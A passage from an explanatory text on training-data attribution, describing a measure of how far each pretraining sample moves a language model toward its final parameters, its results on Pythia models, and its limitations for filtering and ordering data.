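Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, replace the target task with the end of the training run. They measure how far a training sample moves the model towards its final parameters $\theta^*$. If a training step changes the parameters from $\theta_t$ to $\theta_t + \Delta_t$, the contribution of its batch is the drop in squared distance,

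$$\lVert\theta^*-\theta_t\rVert^2 - \lVert\theta^*-\theta_{t+1}\rVert^2 = 2\Delta_t^\top(\theta^*-\theta_t) - \lVert\Delta_t\rVert^2.$$

Under plain stochastic gradient descent, $\Delta_t$ is the sum of the changes $\Delta_{t,k}$ from the individual samples, so each sample gets a share:

$$2\Delta_{t,k}^\top(\theta^*-\theta_t) - \Delta_{t,k}^\top\Delta_t.$$

The shares add up to the batch's contribution. A sample has a negative share if it pushes the model away from where training ends. Anyone with the saved checkpoints and the training data can estimate the shares without retraining.

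Nishida and colleagues applied this to 18 versions of Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the Pile. For the 1.4-billion-parameter version, the average contribution peaked after about 40,000 of the 143,000 training steps. In this middle period, with contributions rescaled to positive values, the highest-perplexity fifth of the texts accounted for about 25% of the total and the lowest-perplexity fifth for about 15%. This fits the finding by Ankner and colleagues that the high-perplexity half of the Pile made the best training set. Texts about literature contributed relatively more early in training, and texts about science and computers contributed relatively more later.

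When Nishida and colleagues instead computed TracIn-style scores for the loss on particular subjects, the results depended strongly on the subject, and the shift from literature to science did not appear consistently. A measure that isn't tied to a task therefore makes it easier to compare stages of one training run.

For filtering, this measure has a serious weakness, because the final parameters include the effects of bad data. In the fields example, training on all five fields ends at a slope of 0.535. Suppose training is at a slope of 0.8 and takes one step, with a step size of 0.001 for each field's squared error. The ten-sack field that gave 4 tonnes contributes +0.037, and the other four fields together contribute −0.005. Yet the ten-sack field is the one that harms predictions for test fields with one to four sacks. The outlier scores well because it largely determined where training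 ended. The scores would be the same for a test field with eight sacks, where the outlier helps.

Removing a text would also change the end point, which the measure treats as fixed. The measure's rankings hardly changed when Nishida and colleagues used the parameters from step 140,000 as the end point, but much earlier end points gave very different rankings. Distance between parameters is an imperfect guide to behaviour, because a large change in some parameters may barely alter a model's answers. The formula for single samples also assumes plain stochastic gradient descent, but the Pythia models were trained with an adaptive optimiser.

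A negative share is therefore a weak reason to delete a text. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, fewer than 1% of the sampled texts had a negative share for most of the first half of training, but 8 to 10% did near the end. As a model approaches its final parameters, an ordinary text can easily push it slightly past them or to one side, so negative shares became more common even though the data had not become worse.

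The measure may be more useful for deciding when to use a text. Some developers already add more mathematics and code late in pretraining, and the growing contribution of scientific and technical text in the Pythia runs is consistent with that practice. Nishida and colleagues did not train models on a different order or mixture of texts, so they do not know whether using the measure would improve a model.
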